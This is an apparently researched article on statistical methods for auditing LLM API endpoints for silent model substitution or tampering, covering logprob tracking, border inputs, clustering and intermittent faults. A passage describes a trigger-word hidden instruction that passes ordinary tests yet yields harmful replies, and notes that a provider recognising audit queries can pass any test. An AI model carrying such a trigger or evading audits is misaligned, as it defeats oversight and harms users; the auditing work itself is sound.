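In *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012) let the tester name a set of outcomes and draw only from that set. Suppose half of 100,000 tokens are 20% more likely than average and half are 20% less likely. Two tokens picked at random have different probabilities half the time, and draws between them then split 60–40. About 200 draws from a pair that differs have an 80% chance of revealing the difference, while counting matches among all the tokens took 28,000 answers. Some endpoints allow such restrictions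 through a logit bias, which lets the user add an amount to chosen tokens' scores. Adding the same large amount to two tokens' scores practically excludes the other tokens and leaves the odds between the two unchanged. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* lists logit bias among the settings that gpt-5-chat-latest accepts.

### Log Probability Tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built an audit on the log-probabilities (logprobs) that some endpoints return with each token. They send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Over two weeks, the logprobs that GPT-4.1 returned for this prompt fluctuated around stable averages, so the test compares averages:

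1. Collect N replies at each of two times, with the logprobs of the top tokens.
2. If a token is missing from a reply's list, give it the lowest logprob in that list.
3. Average each token's logprob over the N replies, giving aᵢ for the first time and bᵢ for the second.
4. Compute S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| over the m tokens seen.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two times to get a p-value.

Ten replies on each side can be enough because a logprob contains much more information than a sampled token. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, one sampled token carries Fisher information p(1−p) about the gap between their scores. This is never above 1/4, so a sampled token gives at most as much information as one measurement of the gap with a standard error of 2. If the logprobs measure the gap with a standard error of σ, one reading gives as much information as at least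 4/σ² sampled tokens, or 1,600 if σ is 0.05. But averaging removes only noise that varies independently between requests. If the server is busier during one of the two samples, the averages may differ even though the model is the same.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers created TinyChange, a benchmark of deliberately small changes. It makes 58 variants of a model in several ways:

- fine-tuning for between 1 and 512 steps, with one conversation per step
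- the same with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to the weights
- pruning, which sets between a thousandth of the weights and all of them to zero
- adding random noise to the weights.

The fine-tuning conversations are real exchanges between users and GPT-4, chosen to resemble what the models would already write. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed their prompts with random traffic to reproduce server noise. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so a test no better than chance scores 0.5.

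| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in accuracy. The yearly costs are for one reply per prompt per hour, but each test in the benchmark used ten from each side. Ten new replies an hour would cost about $1.40 a year with logprobs and about $1,460 with Model Equality Testing.

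Logprobs had a larger advantage on the smallest changes. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were pruned, and the algebra questions only when a sixteenth were. Log Probability Tracking reached it with a thousandth pruned, the smallest fraction in the benchmark, and also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method, probably because it changes the weights so little. In the smallest model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step.

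### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the next day's, using a fixed rule instead of p-values. The rule flags a change if S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. It flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Chutes had 11, Fireworks nine, and OpenAI none in nearly seven endpoint-years of monitoring.

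No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one change was probably superficial, because the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

The rule is also much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. An S of 1.0 means that the average token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the monitoring could easily have missed a single step of fine-tuning. S gives every listed token equal weight, so if the top token has probability 0.999, the probabilities of the other 19 could all change by that factor without any user noticing.

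The main limitation is that many endpoints don't return logprobs. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, 164 (23%) did. Newer models often don't provide them. A user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models". Chauvin has urged providers to return logprobs, especially for open-weight models, where outsiders can't use them to steal secrets.

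### Choosing the experiment

The choice of prompt hardly matters when an auditor can see logprobs. A 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over a prompt consisting of the letter "x". An auditor who sees only answers can gain much more by choosing prompts well.

Herman Chernoff studied this kind of choice in 1959. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) contrasts his test with Wald's sequential test, in which the tester decides only when to stop. In Chernoff's test, the tester also decides which experiment to run next. After each observation, the tester finds the hypothesis that best fits the data and draws the next experiment at random from a distribution suited to that hypothesis. The test ends when the best hypothesis is sufficiently more likely than the next best. Chernoff proved that this test is asymptotically optimal as the allowed error probability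 shrinks.

For an auditor with one suspected substitute, the best prompt is the one with the largest KL divergence between the two models' answers. A prompt with ten times the divergence of the colour prompt needs about a tenth as many answers. Chernoff's proof assumes that every experiment can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, but a prompt that both models always answer with "Paris" can't distinguish them. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes this assumption by using a test that occasionally chooses an experiment at random.

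An auditor watching for unannounced changes usually has no list of hypotheses, but doesn't need one to look for near-ties, as Chauvin and colleagues do.

### Why ties are so sensitive

Suppose the weights move a small distance s in the direction h. The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the answer probabilities with respect to the weights, so the probabilities change by about d = sJh. One answer's chi-square divergence is dᵀF⁻¹d, where F is diag(p) − ppᵀ with one category dropped. This equals s² times the squared signal-to-noise ratio

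SNR²(h) = hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh

For fixed error rates, the number of answers needed is inversely proportional to this ratio.

The softmax formula, which turns scores into probabilities, simplifies it. Raising the score of token j changes pᵢ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ/T if i and j differ, and pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/T if they are the same. These are the entries of Σ/T, where Σ is diag(p) − ppᵀ for all the tokens. If J_z contains the derivatives of the scores, then J is ΣJ_z/T with one row dropped. Substituting this puts F⁻¹ between two copies of Σ, and the product reduces to a single Σ:

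SNR²(h) = (1/T²) · hᵀJ_zᵀ Σ J_z h

The vector v = J_z h lists how fast each token's score changes. The formula is the variance of vᵢ when token i is drawn from p, divided by T². If all the scores change at the same rate, the probabilities stay the same and the variance is zero.

Lowering the temperature T increases 1/T² but also changes p. If a single token has the highest score, leading the next by Δ, every other token's probability is at most e^(−Δ/T). The variance then shrinks exponentially in 1/T, faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, p approaches a uniform distribution over them. The variance then approaches a positive constant, and the ratio grows without limit, unless the tied scores all move by exactly the same amount. Chauvin and colleagues prove that a change in a random direction breaks the tie with probability one.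 They call prompts with such ties border inputs.

With two tokens whose scores differ by g, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). If g shifts by δ, the chi-square divergence is approximately

δ² p(1−p)/T²

At an exact tie, p(1−p) is 1/4, and the earlier formula n ≈ 6.2/χ² gives about 25T²/δ² answers. For δ = 0.01, that is about 247,000 answers at temperature 1. At temperature 0.01, the first token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. That change is too large for the approximation, but a direct calculation gives 27 answers. The table assumes that the auditor knows both distributions and wants 5% false alarms and 80% power.

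| Initial gap between the two scores | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 247,000 | 2,500 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 248,000 | 3,100 | over 80,000 |
| 1 | 314,000 | 14 million | practically impossible |

At temperature 1 the gap makes little difference, but at low temperatures even a small gap makes the change hard to detect. When the tie is not exact, the best temperature is about 0.42 times the gap. For a gap of 0.1, the best temperature is 0.042, and detecting the change takes about 1,400 answers.

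### Noise sets a limit

In practice, the ratio can't grow without limit, because a live endpoint's scores vary slightly between identical requests. Two real-valued scores should almost never tie exactly, and Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they found to this variation and to rounding.

In a simple model, server noise shifts the score gap by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. At temperature zero, an answer shows only whether the noisy gap was positive or negative. At a tie, this provides 2/π, or 64%, of the information that a reading of the gap would give. Detecting a shift of 0.01 with σ = 0.05 would take about 240 answers, compared with 155 readings of the gap from logprobs. The two methods would be nearly equally sensitive at a tie, but the border-input method also requires finding the tie.

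This model also suggests a risk that, if the frequencies at temperature zero depend on server noise, a change in traffic or hardware could shift them without any change to the weights. Other evidence also suggests that temperature zero is unusual. On 93 endpoints, Chauvin found that the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit as the temperature fell toward zero, but differed from that limit at exactly zero. He suspects that some providers treat zero as a special case, but says this shouldn't cause such a jump.

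### Finding and using border inputs

The method, B3IT, first sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Two tries per prompt would work almost as well. If a fraction f of prompts are even ties between two first tokens, finding one takes 4/f queries on average with two tries and 2/3 of a query less with three. The auditor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference.

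Chauvin and colleagues first propose a simple detection rule, which reports a change if any token appears in only one of the two samples. The rule almost never misses a tie that has collapsed to a single token, because the 50 reference answers almost certainly contain both tokens. But it produces many false alarms when the new sample is small. With two equally likely tokens and three new answers, all three answers are the same 25% of the time, causing a false alarm. With five such prompts, at least one gives a false alarm 76% of the time. The rate is higher when the probabilities are uneven, reaching 52% for a single prompt with an 80–20 split.

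The researchers' own lower bound implies that with three new answers, no rule can reduce the sum of the two error rates below 1/16, so the auditor needs more answers. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly tests below 5%, the simple rule needs about 21 answers from each of five evenly tied prompts, seven times as many as the researchers used.

In their experiments, they instead averaged the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference over five prompts, with three answers each. If the reference is evenly split between two answers, the distance for one prompt is 1/2 when all three new answers agree and 1/6 otherwise. The average is therefore 1/2 only when the three answers agree on every prompt. If nothing has changed, this happens with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, which would still mean eight or nine false alarms a year with hourly tests. Raising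 an alarm when the answers agree on at least four of the five prompts would catch more changes, but it would increase the false-alarm rate to 1.6%.

### How it did on the benchmark

The researchers tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using an extended version of TinyChange. Among 20,000 candidate prompts per model, they found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs. Taking ten answers from each of five prompts gave better results than taking 50 from one.

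B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 and would cost $2.20 a year for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero had an AUC of 0.61 for about the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Its results were close to those of Log Probability Tracking, as the calculation with server noise would suggest.

An auditor who wants to set an alarm needs the test's power at a stated false-alarm rate, separately for each size of change. An average AUC of 0.9 does not provide this, and it does not mean 10% false alarms or 90% power. If the statistic were normally distributed with the same spread before and after a change, an AUC of 0.9 would give 57% power with 5% false alarms, but only about 0.5% power at the six-in-a-million level that keeps a year of hourly tests nearly free of false alarms. An average of 0.9 could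 also come from a test that always detects 80% of the changes and does no better than chance on the rest, which would have about 80% power even at the strictest level.

### How it did on live endpoints

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. In their conference abstract, Chauvin and colleagues claim that border inputs are easy to find only for endpoints without reasoning. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so the researchers couldn't observe the first token.

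An auditor generally can't reuse one endpoint's border inputs on another. A border input at one provider had only 2.4 times the usual odds of being one at another provider of the same model. If 3% of prompts are border inputs, that raises the chance to about 7%. Differences in hardware, software or precision could explain why so few border inputs are shared. The method is therefore better suited to comparing an endpoint with its own past than with a trusted copy of the model.

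The monitoring experiment used an earlier set of 93 endpoints. The researchers found border inputs on 53 of them and queried those endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. Sampling luck is unlikely to produce that pattern, though a lasting change in server conditions might.

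Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight, the Mistral replacement described earlier. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected its customers from that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two companies may have done the same. This is weak evidence, because the changelog describes a different provider. The researchers cite no outside evidence for the remaining five. The confirmed change was a complete replacement, which cheaper or less sensitive tests could probably have caught. The experiment therefore shows that daily monitoring is practical, but not how often the alarms are right or how many small changes the method missed.

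### Models without a temperature setting

Many newer models do not let users set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit it, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the service ignores it for that model. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that GPT-5-nano accepts only the default value of 1. At that temperature, the table above gives 247,000 answers for an exact tie and 314,000 for a gap of 1, so finding ties saves little. A prompt can still help if the change moves its scores by different amounts, but the auditor can't easily identify such prompts in advance.

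Reasoning also removes most of the cost advantage. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2 always uses thinking, adjusts the amount automatically, and costs $40 per million output tokens. If each reply used 200 thinking tokens, sending B3IT's 15 queries every hour would cost over $1,000 a year.

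## What does a test that finds no change fail to rule out?

Suppose an auditor returns to the colour prompt after a month and collects 200 answers, and the test finds no change. The provider may still have changed how the model answers other prompts, served a different model the day before, or made a change too small to detect with 200 answers. If the answers were not independent, they contain less information than the auditor thinks.

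### Prompts that nobody sampled

Counts from one prompt are evidence about other prompts only if changes tend to affect many prompts at once. Fine-tuning often affects many prompts, which is why Gao and colleagues could use prompts from Wikipedia to detect training on code. But if a provider added a filter that rewrites only replies about one medicine, the answers to the colour prompt would have exactly the same distribution as before.

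Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, prove a limit on any test in which an auditor draws N prompts at random from some test distribution and gets one reply to each. Let ε be the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new replies to a prompt, averaged over the test distribution. The test's power exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most Nε. If ε is zero, the power equals the false-alarm rate however many replies the auditor collects.

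The proof treats each prompt and its reply as one observation. The prompts have the same distribution before and after the change, so the distance between the two distributions of observations is ε. For N independent observations, the distance is at most Nε, and no test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than that distance.

For the colour prompt, the bound is very loose. It implies that eight answers could be enough for 80% power with 5% false alarms, but the best test needs more than a hundred. The bound is more useful for changes that affect few prompts. If one request in 100,000 mentions the medicine, ε is at most 0.00001 over ordinary requests, and a test needs at least 75,000 ordinary requests to reach the same power and false alarm rate. An auditor who thought to ask about the medicine might need only a few requests.

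Su and colleagues also ran experiments with open-weight models. They gave 120 tasks to an unaltered system and to six versions with one altered component each, such as the model, the system prompt or the step that processes finished replies. Each system ran every task nine times, which produced 7,560 replies in total. Several evaluators then accepted or rejected the replies.

| Evaluator | Accepted from the unaltered system | Accepted from the altered systems, on average |
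|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |

The paper concludes that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering. The evidence for this is mixed, because the Qwen judge separated altered from unaltered systems slightly better than the fixed rules did. The evaluators also graded each reply separately, whereas a statistical test compares rates. When the processing of finished replies was altered, the rules accepted 61.9% of replies. An auditor who knew that the normal rate was 97.6% could detect this drop with ten randomly chosen tasks. Reporting a change when the rules reject at least two of the ten replies gives a power of about 94% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

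The choice of tasks mattered more. Under the same change, none of the replies passed on tasks that probed for secrets, but nearly all passed on tasks unrelated to the change.

In another experiment, a hidden instruction took effect only when a certain word appeared in the request. On the ordinary tasks, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system always made the same decisions as the unaltered one. On 58 tasks that contained the word, 81% of its replies were harmful, compared with 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for a larger Qwen model.

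Su and colleagues present this as a case where ε is zero on the test distribution, but they compared decisions at temperature zero, not probabilities. An extra instruction may well shift the probabilities of ordinary replies too, and the text-comparison tests described earlier have detected hidden instructions. The experiment shows that pass/fail grading can miss such a change, but it doesn't show that every test would.

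They recommend that evaluation reports list a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each component next to the score. Comparing hashes requires no replies and can reveal changes that affect only unsampled prompts. But someone has to vouch for the hashes, and the method covers only the listed components. When the researchers changed the temperature, an unlisted setting, a third of the outputs changed but every hash still matched. A harmless rewording of the system prompt, however, was flagged as a change.

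Without hashes, an auditor can improve coverage by drawing prompts at random from the customer's own requests. If 300 such prompts show no change, and the test on each would reliably detect one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the customer's requests are affected. But a provider that can recognise audit queries can pass any test that uses them.

### Answers that come in clusters

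Wu and colleagues warn that caching, batching and session routing can make answers depend on each other. For example, all the requests in a session may go to the same server.

Suppose the answers come in clusters of m, such as one session each, and two answers in the same cluster have correlation ρ. Record each answer as 1 if it is blue and 0 if not. Each record has variance p(1−p), and each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs in a cluster adds a covariance of ρp(1−p). The number of blue answers in a cluster therefore has variance

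mp(1−p) · [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is called the design effect, a term from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. For clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.8. So 200 queries give as much information as about 71 independent ones. Pearson's test would need about 580 answers to detect the colour change, instead of 206.

A correlation of 0.2 would arise if one session in five returned the same cached reply ten times and the others behaved normally. *New improved estimators for overdispersion in models with clustered multinomial data* (Alonso-Revenga, Martín and Pardo, 2015) describes this model and others with the same covariance, including one in which each cluster has its own probabilities, as could happen if servers differ slightly.

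Clustering also causes false alarms. Brier showed in 1980 that under one model of clustering, Pearson's statistic and the likelihood-ratio statistic behave like multiples of chi-square variables in large samples. If the multiple, which is the design effect, is 2.8, Pearson's statistic for four colours exceeds its 5% threshold of 7.81 whenever a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2.79. This happens about 42% of the time when the deployed model hasn't changed.

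An auditor who has sampled several sessions can estimate the design effect. For N sessions of m answers each, Brier's estimate is

m/((N−1)(k−1)) · Σ (p̂ᵢₛ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ

where p̂ᵢₛ is the frequency of answer i in session s, p̂ᵢ is its overall frequency, and the sum covers all answers and sessions. The auditor then divides Pearson's statistic by the estimate. For example, a statistic of 9.0 has a p-value of 0.03 at face value and 0.36 after division by 2.8.

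This correction assumes that all answers cluster to the same degree. Rao and Scott (1984), in *On Chi-Squared Tests for Multiway Contingency Tables with Cell Proportions*, treat the general case, in which the statistic behaves like a weighted sum of independent chi-square variables with one degree of freedom each, and the weights are design effects. If the weights are 1, 1 and 6.4, their average is again 2.8, but dividing the statistic by that average leaves a false-alarm rate of about 8%. Skinner (2018), in *Analysis of Categorical Data for Complex Surveys*, describes a second correction that accounts for unequal weights. He also reports simulations by Roland Thomas and J. N. K. Rao in which both corrections kept false-alarm rates much closer to the intended level than a Wald test did, which uses an estimated covariance matrix.

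A permutation test that shuffles whole sessions instead of single answers does not require an estimate of the design effect. It needs at least four sessions on each side to reach a p-value below 5%. Eight sessions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 3%. With three sessions on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 10%.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. In the DeepSeek audit by Wu and colleagues, each provider answered each prompt 50 times. If those 50 answers had a correlation of 0.06, the design effect would be about 3.9, and roughly one audit in a hundred would show a divergence as large as DigitalOcean's even if the endpoint were faithful. But four further batches from DigitalOcean gave similar divergences, between 0.121 and 0.148, which is unlikely to happen every time by chance. Repeating an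 audit in separate periods is a good safeguard against clustering.

Sending every prompt in a fresh session also reduces clustering, but it can miss changes that appear only later in a session. According to Anthropic, one of the Claude Code bugs of spring 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An auditor who used only fresh sessions would never have triggered it.

### Faults that come and go

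A test on pooled answers also assumes that the distribution stays the same while the auditor collects them. The routing fault at Anthropic in 2025 broke this assumption because it affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. It was also one of three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse replies | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform |
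| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Error in selecting tokens | Late August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault stayed at a low level for 24 days. An auditor using the colour prompt would have needed about 75,000 answers a day to detect it in that time, if the wrong servers followed the new colour distribution. If those servers had named a fifth colour 5% of the time, about 13 answers an hour would have been enough. Anthropic's account doesn't give the size of the actual difference, so we can't tell which case is closer.

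Pooling the worst hour's answers with those from 23 normal hours would have reduced the evidence by a factor of 24. An auditor who sampled during the same hour each day could have missed the peak.

The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. With 16% of sessions affected, an auditor who asked 100 questions in a single session would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing unusual. An auditor who opened 20 separate sessions would have had a 97% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Stickiness made some users' experience much worse than one would expect from the overall percentages. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misrouted message.

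Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. An audit that found no change on either platform would have been little evidence about Anthropic's own API.

The stray characters would have been the easiest symptom to recognise, since a healthy model almost never puts Thai into an English reply. If one 500-token reply in 1,000 contained some, an auditor would need about 3,000 full replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one that did. With one-token answers, the auditor would need about 1.5 million requests, because each answer has only one token in which the fault could appear.

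The token-selection error shows how much sampling settings can matter. If it removed blue from 5% of colour answers at temperature 1, Pearson's test would need about 1,900 answers to detect the change. At temperature zero, a healthy model would always answer blue, so about 60 answers would probably include a wrong colour, provided the error also occurred at that temperature. But the error appeared only at certain batch sizes and changed depending on which operations ran before or after it, so an auditor sampling at a quiet time of day might never have encountered it.

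Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Counting answers avoids that problem because a wrong token changes the counts even if the model would have recovered from it. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Neither cause nor harm

When a test does find a difference, the counts don't show what caused it, and outside confirmation can be hard to get. A public changelog confirmed only one of the eight lasting changes that Chauvin and colleagues found.

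The size of the difference is also a poor guide to its harm, as the near-zero correlation between divergence and Terminal-Bench scores in the DeepSeek audit suggests. A substitute can even do better than the original model, as when Su and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B and the pass rate rose from 92.8% to 100%.

Total variation limits the possible harm: if every reply costs the customer between 0 and L, a change of ε in total variation raises the average cost by at most εL. Suppose a model starts giving a reply that costs $1 million to one request in 10,000. The total variation distance is only 0.0001, but the average cost rises by $100 per request. If the model instead replaces "Hello" with "Hi" in half of its replies, the distance is 0.5, but the change probably costs nothing. An auditor should therefore decide which changes matter before choosing the categories and the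 sample size.

### Reporting a negative result

A test with little power usually finds no change whether or not there is one. Pearson's test on 50 colour answers has about 25% power to detect the change in the running example. If an auditor thought beforehand that this change was as likely as no change, a negative result should lower the probability of the change only from 50% to 44%. With 206 answers and 80% power, the same result would lower it to 17%.

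Anthropic's account of the spring 2026 problems includes a possible example. Weeks of testing found no loss of quality from an instruction to be brief, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. If the drop was from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, an evaluation with 200 separate tasks for each version would have detected it only about 16% of the time at the 5% level.

Anyone reporting a negative result should therefore state how large a change the test could have detected. For the colour prompt, any change of ε in total variation moves the probability of some event by ε. "Blue" is the event with probability closest to one half, at 0.70, so the chi-square divergence is at least ε²/(0.70 × 0.30). Pearson's test has 80% power when n times the divergence is 10.9, so it has at least 80% power to detect any change larger than about 1.5/√n. Clustering multiplies this limit by the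 square root of the design effect.

| Answers | Detectable change in total variation, independent answers | Same, with a design effect of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

These figures assume a known reference. With two samples of equal size, they are about 1.4 times as large.

It is better to choose the detectable change before the test and calculate the sample size from it than to calculate power afterwards from the observed difference, which mostly restates the p-value. Wu and colleagues provide a table of sample sizes, based on their 12 prompts and a correction for comparing six providers. For 90% power, detecting a mean KL divergence of 0.10 takes 180 requests per provider, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 1,908.

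A confidence interval shows which changes the data rule out. If 142 of 200 independent answers are blue, the 95% interval for blue's probability is roughly 0.65 to 0.77, which excludes a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 but not a fall to 0.66. An auditor who wants to claim that the endpoint is equivalent to the reference, within a stated margin, should run an equivalence test.

A report on the colour prompt might then read: "From 1 to 7 December we collected 230 answers to one prompt at temperature 1, each in a new session at a random time. Pearson's test at the 5% level found no change from the known reference. If the answers were independent, the test had at least 80% power against any change of 0.10 or more in total variation that lasted all week." A change that lasted only one day would have had to be seven times as large for the test to have the same power.
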